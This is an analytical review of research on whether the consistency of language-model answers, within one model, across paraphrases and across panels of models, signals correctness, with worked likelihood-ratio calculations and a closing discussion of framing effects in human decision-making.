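Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, sent multiple-choice questions to open models ten times each without rewording them. They called an answer consistent if at least nine of the ten replies matched. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B gave consistent answers to only 11% of general-knowledge questions. Of those answers, 94% were right, compared with the model's average accuracy of 43%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B, at temperature 0.3, was consistent on 98% of the questions and right on 81% of those, almost exactly its accuracy on the whole test.

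Ding examined agreement on harder questions, using coursework from 53 students in a graduate computer science course. The students sent questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, taking 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The students collected 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

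For each model and test, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the most common answer was right. The correlations were all positive but ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the lowest correlation on each test. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all the GPQA cases, and agreement lowered that error rate by about four points, to 48%. The 48% error rate therefore reflects how hard the questions were for this model more than the effect of agreement.

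Likelihood ratios make it easier to compare results from tests of different difficulty. We can calculate them from the published figures by dividing the odds that a stable answer is right by the odds that any answer is right. In the table, "right overall" refers to the most common answer to each question. For the Llama models and BioMistral-7B, an answer is stable if at least nine of ten replies share it, and for the GPT models, if at least 80% of the samples do.

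| Model and test | Stable | Right overall | Right when stable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge, temperature 1.0 | 11% | 57% | 94% | about 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge, temperature 0.3 | 53% | 61% | 81% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA, with written reasoning | 59% | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA, direct answers | 59% | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA, direct answers | 77% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
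| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge, temperature 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 81% | 1.0 |
| BioMistral-7B, medical exam, temperature 0.3 | 75% | 37% | 34% | 0.9 |

The ratio was close to 1 for Llama-3.3-70B because its wrong answers were almost as stable as its right ones. About 18 of every 19 wrong answers passed the consistency test. Its stable answers were still much more likely to be right than GPT-4.1's stable answers on GPQA, but only because more of its answers were right overall. For BioMistral-7B, a small model with extra medical training, stability was weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

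Agreement can be a better sign that an answer is right at a higher temperature. For the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the share of consistent answers to general-knowledge questions from 79% to 50%, but raised the accuracy of the consistent answers from 73% to 86%. On the medical exam, however, the same change lowered the accuracy of BioMistral-7B's consistent answers from 34% to 20%.

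GPT-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement equally often with and without written reasoning, but written reasoning lowered the error rate among those answers from 39% to 28%.

The students in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, so GPT-4.1 received some questions in several wordings. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tried the question with GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement among the samples, but at most 30% of the samples were correct. Rewording would probably not have exposed many of these errors, although typically only two or three students tried each question.

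The 48% figure may not apply to other models, because the GPT-4.1 family dates from April 2025 and Ding did not test models trained to reason at length before answering. The students also did not record which versions they used, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1-mini but was no more accurate. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so a few answers counted as errors may have been correct.

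### Multiple choice and open answers

Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA in all six of Ding's comparisons. For GPT-4.1-mini with direct answers, for example, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.26 to 0.35 on GPQA. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and Wu and colleagues' two lowest scores also came from multiple-choice tests.

The answer format probably explains part of this, because answers to open-ended questions are less likely to match by luck. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time when there are four options, but only one time in a thousand when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so format can't be the whole explanation.

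A model's preference for one position in the list of options can also produce agreement. Ding tested for this on 48 GPQA questions, sampling 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across the orders on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread.

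So on many questions, agreement was high because the model kept choosing the same letter, rather than the same answer. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options, but the test had only 48 questions, so the true drop could be much smaller.

### Answers that survive every paraphrase

The experiments so far mostly measured agreement between repeated samples or changes caused by extra text, but Faghih and colleagues tested paraphrases directly. On one of their measures, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers the original and every paraphrase correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right, but only 25.0% right under every wording. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the figures were 76.3% and 58.5%.

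This strict score measures how often right answers stay right. To work out how often stable answers are right, we also need to know how often the model stayed wrong. On TruthfulQA, when GPT-4.1 got the original question right, it was right under every wording 77% of the time. When it didn't, its answers kept the same label, either incorrect or not attempted, 46% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7. GPT-4.1 was right on about 84% of the questions where the label never changed, compared with 76% of all the original questions.

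The real value of stability may be somewhat higher, because these labels don't show changes from one wrong answer to another. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.1.

### What reasoning changes

Faghih and colleagues also ran the Qwen-3 models with and without long reasoning. The results for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA show that stable answers can become more reliable even when stability is hardly better evidence of correctness. The comparison is rough because the two settings cover somewhat different sets of questions.

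| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 47% | 73% |
| Right answers that stayed right under every wording | 64% | 83% |
| Other answers whose label never changed | 50% | 61% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Right when the label never changed | 53% | 79% |

Reasoning made both right and wrong answers more stable, so the likelihood ratio barely changed. Stable answers became much more likely to be right because the model was right more often overall.

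Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a similar effect in 74,944 samples from five tests. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on. The effect remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the models got wrong both with and without reasoning. This is evidence against the explanation that reasoning just corrects the easy mistakes and leaves the harder questions, where models might share one tempting error.

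On questions with open answers, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. This weakens the assumption behind majority voting that mistakes lead to different answers. A model that reasons may still be the better choice if it makes fewer mistakes, even if the remaining ones are harder to notice.

Turning reasoning on can also change what other measures of confidence indicate. In some of Althoubi's tests, a high probability for the model's answer predicted that the answer was right when reasoning was off but wrong when it was on. A tester who calibrates a measure in one mode should check it again before using it in the other.

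### Comparing models with one another

All these results compare answers from the same model. Someone choosing between models would instead want to know whether the more consistent one is more reliable.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite in medicine. They use "self-consistency" to mean that a model's judgement of its own work matches what it set out to produce, rather than that its answers agree across repeated samples. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then answers it. They ran 3,951 tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

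They then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after an adjustment for their accuracy on ordinary medical questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, an increase of 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. With only ten models, one or two unusual ones could strongly influence this result.

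When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical topics within one model, however, the model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on the topics where it was more consistent. The relationship they found across models might help a hospital choose one, but it gives a doctor who already uses a model no reason to distrust that model's most consistent answers.

The relationship across models may come from a tendency to approve whatever they read. A model with this tendency will nearly always endorse its own work, which makes it look consistent, and it may also be slow to notice a missing warning in medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of concepts. The relationship also became much weaker when they left out one test, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

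*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports another negative relationship in medicine, and this one did hold within each of the six models tested. The more often a model repeated its answer to a clinical question, the lower its explanation scored for faithfulness, with a rank correlation of −0.47. This result concerns the explanations, not whether the answers were correct. A model could repeat a correct diagnosis and still give a poor account of how it got there.

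For someone choosing between models, overall accuracy is a better guide than consistency. In Pinhanez and colleagues' study, at temperature 0.3, the correlation across models between average accuracy and the accuracy of consistent answers was 0.91 on the medical exam and 0.70 on the general-knowledge test. Both figures come from small and medium-sized open models, but the reason for them applies to any model. When most of a model's answers are stable, their accuracy can't be very different from its overall accuracy.

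### Better answers without a guarantee

Agreement can be useful even when it is poor evidence that a particular answer is right. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a model's answers agree. The rule used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, without making the most common answer wrong more often.

Using agreement to decide which questions need a stronger model worked less well. Ding simulated a system that passed a question to the more expensive GPT-4.1 when a cheaper model's answers had low agreement. At best, the system answered 36% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1-mini answered them all. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate.

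Voting can also lower accuracy, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports for small models on most of the hard science problems in its tests. This fits Bay and Yearick's point that extra samples hurt when a model's most common answer is wrong. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) likewise found that agreement is an unreliable sign of correctness in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps.

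A more elaborate vote may not solve the problem. Althoubi tried weighting the votes by various measures of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test. None beat a simple majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

The first version of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* went further and claimed that a model's confidence on these hard problems does not indicate whether it is correct. A later version corrected this claim, which is false across questions. A model can be more confident, on average, about the questions it gets right, even if a wrong answer to a particular question becomes more likely to win as votes are added.

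## Errors that survive every framing and recur across models

A stable answer is weaker evidence of truth when more of the model's wrong answers are also stable, and the share of errors that are stable varies greatly between sets of questions. Ganesh and colleagues compared several benchmarks using 16 older open models. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, persisted across prompts, while many more errors on Med-HALT, the medical benchmark, changed with the prompt.

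We can use their totals to calculate the minimum share of questions that a model got wrong every time. Llama3-8B-Instruct got about 61% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong on a typical run but changed its answer on only 17% of them across runs, so it must have gotten at least 44% wrong every time. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 65% of the Med-HALT questions wrong and changed its answer on about 60%, so the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 5%.

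Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. The researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, which can change the answer of any model that favours one position, but on TruthfulQA they shuffled only the worked examples before the question. Rewording the question may change more of the wrong answers, since many of GPT-4.1's failures on TruthfulQA changed in paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues.

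### What error detectors detect

Many tools are meant to flag a model's errors by measuring its uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues tested four, including one that compares an answer with fresh samples and one that uses the probability the model assigns to its own text. For each of the 16 models, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and those of stable and unstable answers.

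On TruthfulQA, none of the four tools separated right from wrong answers at the usual 5% significance level, but all four separated stable from unstable ones. Across three benchmarks, the differences were significant in 6 of 12 tests for correctness and 11 of 12 for stability. These results are averages, so a tool could still be useful on individual questions. But a tool that measures only uncertainty will tend to miss errors the model makes with confidence.

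When the researchers gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, more answers became both stable and correct. Many persistent errors also became unstable, because retrieval returned different passages for different wordings of a question.

Tan and colleagues studied errors that a model repeated in all 16 of its answers to one prompt. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. As the models got larger, the number of errors that varied from answer to answer fell sharply, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

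A larger model's stable answers can still be more reliable, even if more of its errors are stable as a share of the total. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gives 300 stable right answers, 100 stable wrong ones and 400 unstable wrong ones. A larger model gives 700 stable right answers, 100 stable wrong ones and 100 unstable wrong ones. The larger model's stable answers are right 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model's. But sampling again would expose only half of the larger model's errors, compared with 80% of the smaller model's.

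Semantic entropy measures how much the samples differ in meaning. It worked well on errors that varied, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but on repeated errors its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54. That failure follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can have a lower score. So if the score uses only those same samples, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5.

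One method that doesn't rely on agreement was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activations. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones. So the activations still carried some information about whether a repeated answer was wrong, even though the samples carried none.

### Where persistent errors come from

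Training text is one established source of these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training data. Tracing a particular error to its source is much harder. For example, it is plausible that a model learned from blogs to call aluminium the lightest structural metal, but this remains a conjecture.

The same is true of confusion between similar concepts. Tan and colleagues describe a model that was asked what kind of moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun. It repeatedly answered "a new moon", when the correct answer is a full moon. The two terms are easy to mix up, but no experiment has shown that this is why the model failed.

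Outdated training data must cause some errors, since a model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models a question about a 2024 ruling, and only one answered correctly. They attribute this to the ruling being too recent, but they inferred the cause from reading the question, and some of the models came out more than a year after the ruling.

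Models have a well-established tendency to favor or avoid answer options because of their position. Ding, for example, found that two GPT-4.1 models avoided option D. This tendency can keep a wrong answer stable when the question is paraphrased, but not when the options are deliberately reordered.

*Post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also make a model's answers to the same question more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped those with similar wording. All ten answers from Qwen3-14B fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions before post-training and on 28.5% after it.

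Liu followed another model through its training to find the stage responsible. The share was 0.0% at the start and 1.5% after training on example answers. It rose to 4.0% after *direct preference optimisation*, which makes answers people preferred more likely and those they rejected less likely. A model trained with a different recipe reached only 0.5%, so the effect is not inevitable. The rates also depend heavily on how similar two answers must be to share a group. In Liu's main test, comparing answers by meaning instead of by shared word pairs raised the rate from 40% to 79%.

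Liu's result shows that answers become more alike, not that they become false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that post-training reduces some common misconceptions. Post-training may therefore leave a model with fewer false beliefs but make the remaining ones harder to detect by sampling.

Trained stock answers are the least documented source of these errors. Liu cites audits of commercial chatbots in which moderation produced the same refusal every time. But a refusal is not a false answer, and it is unknown how many persistent factual errors come from stock answers.

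### How often a second model makes the same mistake

Changing the instructions to one model may do little about errors like these. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, reports an unsuccessful effort to make a model's repeated attempts fail differently by giving each a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Asking another model instead helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

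In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took pairs of models from two public leaderboards and looked at the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the two models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

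Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. Two models with no publicly known relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

Even models that err independently will agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of mistaken answers, another 20% and the last 10%. When two such models are both wrong, they will give the same answer 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% could therefore come mostly from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The danger to a user is the same whatever the cause, but choosing less similar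 models won't help if nearly every model picks the same wrong option.

Ding used a stricter baseline in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic. The baseline accounted for each model's preference for particular answer letters, but it did not account for tempting options on particular questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
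|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The differences for Haiku and Sonnet are unlikely to be luck, but the one for Opus might be. All four models failed on 6 of the 46 questions. On one of those, they all chose D, but the answer key listed B. The key may be wrong in a case like that, and several good models that found the right answer would then appear to share an error.

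### Panels of models

If two models often make the same mistake, a larger panel may not add much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the most common answer from 100 people.

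The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of these they all gave the same wrong answer. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Since the panel was right on 72.0% overall, unanimity had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. That is useful evidence, but unanimous answers from independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

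To check whether some pairs were hard for everyone, the study sorted them by how much people had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the shortfall with three levels and 14% with ten, but people's disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model. About half of the mistakes on pairs that every judge missed were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", so the models may have shared a stricter standard for contradiction than people use.

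In the Colombian law test, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to shared errors. They report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Unequal ability is probably another reason. The average score was about 75%, so many weaker models could outvote the best one. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar problem in 455 groups of three models. On a hard test, the majority vote averaged ten points below the group's best member. But when the models had similar accuracy, combining them did about 2.7 points better than combining repeated answers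 from the best one.

On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group as a whole "knows" the answers. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because if 15 programs chose randomly among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Correlated forecasts

Forecasts seem to offer a cleaner test because nobody has to write tempting wrong options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three act like a single source with some noise.

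But the way Spiro measured error makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. Suppose two programs pick forecasts at random between 0 and 1, independently of each other, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the programs' errors is then

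(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

So two programs with nothing in common would score nearly as high as the language models. The models were better than random, but the 0.77 doesn't show how much of their error came from a shared bias. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three, on average, overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of this bias in place. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes, but did not test them.

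### Why some studies find little overlap

Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They took the errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated in all its samples and checked whether five other models repeated them too. The overlap ranged from 5.4%, with Llama3.1-70B on trivia, to 28.7%, with the larger Qwen2.5-14B on science.

These figures are very different from the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, but they measure different things. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started with all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. They also counted an error as shared only if the second model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 of its answers.

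Suppose the second model also fails on half of the first model's repeated errors. It favours the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of these joint errors, and in half of those cases it gives that answer every time. Tan and colleagues' definition gives an overlap of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%, while Kim and colleagues' definition gives 60% agreement on joint errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the first two factors. They start with questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, then multiply the chance that both are wrong by the chance that two wrong answers match. A second model can help by lowering either factor. If it is right where the first is wrong, or gives a different wrong answer, the user can see from the disagreement that at least one answer is wrong.

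The form of the answers also matters. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Tan and colleagues compared free answers by meaning, which makes chance matches much less likely. But all the models can also fail together more often when they answer freely. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in both forms. Every question got a correct answer from at least one model in multiple-choice form, but 10 got none in free form. Removing the options takes away lucky guesses, so wrong answers may match less often even as more models are wrong.

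The second model's accuracy also affects the results. Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, shared fewer of Qwen's trivia errors than any of the other four models did. It may have answered many of the remaining questions correctly. Tan and colleagues did not report how many of the answers that didn't match were correct, wrong in a different way or unstable, so their results can't be converted into Kim and colleagues' measure.

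When two models give the same answer, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's false answers. Suppose that 80% of the first model's stable answers are right, and that the second model agrees with 85% of the right ones. Agreement then raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 96% if the second model repeats 15% of the wrong answers, but only to 87% if it repeats half of them.

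Tan and colleagues' percentages are probably too low for this calculation, because someone who asks the second model only once will sometimes get the same wrong answer even if that model would have given different answers when sampled again.

A tester also can't work out how often a whole panel of models will fail from how often pairs of them fail together. Chen points out that different patterns of joint failure can produce identical correlations. Suppose three models each miss 20% of the questions, and any two of them both miss 10%. All three might fail together on the same 10%, or they might never all fail together, with each pair failing on a different 10%. If models that fail together give the same wrong answer, a majority vote is wrong on 10% of the questions in the first case and 30% in the second.

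### Accuracy and independence

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of two models' accuracy from that of their similarity. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and counted a *false agreement* whenever two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between these errors, the rate of false agreement is

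*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces the overlap to 6.8%.

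For probes that read the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing that two models came from different companies was little help in predicting how many errors they shared.

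Using probes instead of the models' stated answers helped more, cutting false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The second term barely changed, going from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes made fewer mistakes than the stated answers, but their mistakes were no more independent.

This may explain why a second model helped Tan and colleagues detect repeated errors. They had the second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined that probe's score with the original probe's. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the original probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. The table shows the results with four second models.

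| Second model | Family | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

At each size, choosing a model from a different family added about 0.01, while choosing a much larger model added over 0.03. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that using both models' activations together detected false agreements no better than using the better single model's alone.

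They also showed that a tester can find some shared errors without an answer key. For example, "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" cannot both be true, so two models that each accept both claims must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between stated answers, depending on the dataset. In the other cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like a correct judgement.

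Agreement between two models is also more reliable on some questions than on others. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On three harder datasets, the typical figure ranged from 8% to 37%.

Among models of similar accuracy, choosing dissimilar ones can still help a little. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' answers to the same open-ended prompts, both together and separately. They rated two models as more similar the more space was saved by compressing their answers together, after adjusting for the answers' length and the characters used. Less similar pairs shared fewer wrong answers on each of the ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict any further reduction. When groups of five models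 answered by majority vote, those chosen for dissimilarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

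## When a different framing should change the answer

One reason not to trust stability is that an error can survive every framing. Another is that a good answer should sometimes change when the framing does. Consistency tests count every change as a fault because they are built on the assumption that the framings are equivalent, but psychologists have argued for decades about when two descriptions are equivalent.

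Their best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the second.

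These choices violate *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman thought this principle so basic that theories of rational choice usually assume it tacitly. The hard part is deciding which descriptions are equivalent.

### Three good reasons to change an answer

An answer may rightly change if the new framing asks a different question, supplies evidence, or changes what the answer is for.

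Many questions depend on context for their meaning. The capital of Georgia is Atlanta in a conversation about American states and Tbilisi in one about the Caucasus. A model that gave the same answer in both contexts would be consistent but wrong in one of them. Similarly, a painter who asks for the lightest metallic pigment probably wants the palest one, not the least dense. A paraphrase can also change a question by accident, and then the answer should change too, although in a consistency test such a paraphrase is a flaw in the measurement.

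Context can supply evidence even when the question stays the same. Suppose someone asks whether to see a doctor about a headache and mentions in passing that their neck is stiff and bright light hurts their eyes. These can be signs of meningitis, so advice to rest and wait would be dangerous, even if it might have been reasonable without the remark. The answer should change only in the direction and to the extent that the evidence supports.

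The purpose of an answer affects how sure we need to be before giving it. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a man started a fire. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities should find that he did, but a criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt should acquit him, even though the probability is the same. Likewise, if only the purpose changes, a model's yes-or-no answer may change but the probability it gives should not. A tester can check this by asking for both.

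### What a choice of words can reveal

It is harder to say whether the answer should change when two framings seem to differ only in style. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that even logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information. "The glass is half empty" and "the glass is half full" are true in exactly the same cases, but a listener can also learn something from which one the speaker chose, because speakers usually have reasons for their choices, even if they don't notice them.

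Suppose, with invented numbers, that people call a glass "half empty" 70% of the time if it was full before and 30% of the time if it was empty before. Otherwise they call it "half full". You think the two histories are equally likely, and then someone says "half empty". The probability that the glass was full before is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

If the person had said "half full", it would have been 0.3. So you could reasonably draw different conclusions about whether someone had been drinking from the glass, even though the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

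Sher and McKenzie therefore propose a stricter standard, *information equivalence*, in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. Two descriptions meet it when a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. It would be irrational to respond to the descriptions differently only if they meet this standard.

Experimental evidence suggests that speakers and listeners behave this way. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people tend to describe a glass or a medical treatment by whichever quantity is above its usual or earlier level, and that listeners can infer that level from the description. Sher and McKenzie later had people roll a six-sided die six times and report the result. When black came up three times, 83% of people reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36% if it had five. A listener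 who thought the two dice equally likely, and then heard the result reported as three black rolls, should therefore raise the probability of the die with one black side from 50% to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%.

In another experiment, participants received a full glass of water and an empty one, and were asked to pour water from one to the other and then hand over "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". They handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Most had no idea what the experiment was about, so they seem to have picked up the information in the wording without looking for it.

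Some familiar framing effects look sensible. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate is 80% than when told its mortality rate is 20%. Someone who doesn't know the typical rate can reasonably take a mention of mortality as a sign that the treatment kills more patients than most.

It is less clear that the disease problem works this way. In a preliminary experiment, Sher and McKenzie told people how many would live and how many would die under each programme, asked which programme they preferred, and had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half of all speakers prefer the certain programme, the probability that a speaker prefers it is 63% if they describe it with "saved" and 27% if they use "die". That could be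 a reason to choose differently, at least if the speaker knows more than the listener. But the participants tended to use both "saved" and "die" to describe the gamble, and the original problem never does this. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leaked information is important in problems of this kind.

A user who asks why a drug is so dangerous may have heard something bad about it, so the wording of the question can be informative. It is uninformative when a tester chose it at random, but the model receives the same text in both cases. If the model becomes slightly more cautious about the drug, it is making an inference that is reasonable for users in general but mistaken in the test.

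How far the answer should shift depends on what else the model has learned. Wording as informative as "half empty" in the example has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. It would raise a probability of 50% to 70%, but 99% only to 99.6%. Equally informative wording against the answer would lower 99% to 97.7%. So if a model has good evidence about the densities of metals, the information in a paraphrase's wording can't justify switching from magnesium to aluminium.

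### Framing and conflicts of value

In 2020 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defended framing effects on different grounds. He argued that a person can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that the outcome is the same. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act.

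Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. He thinks they can be rational in complicated decisions because each description brings out relevant reasons that the other leaves out.

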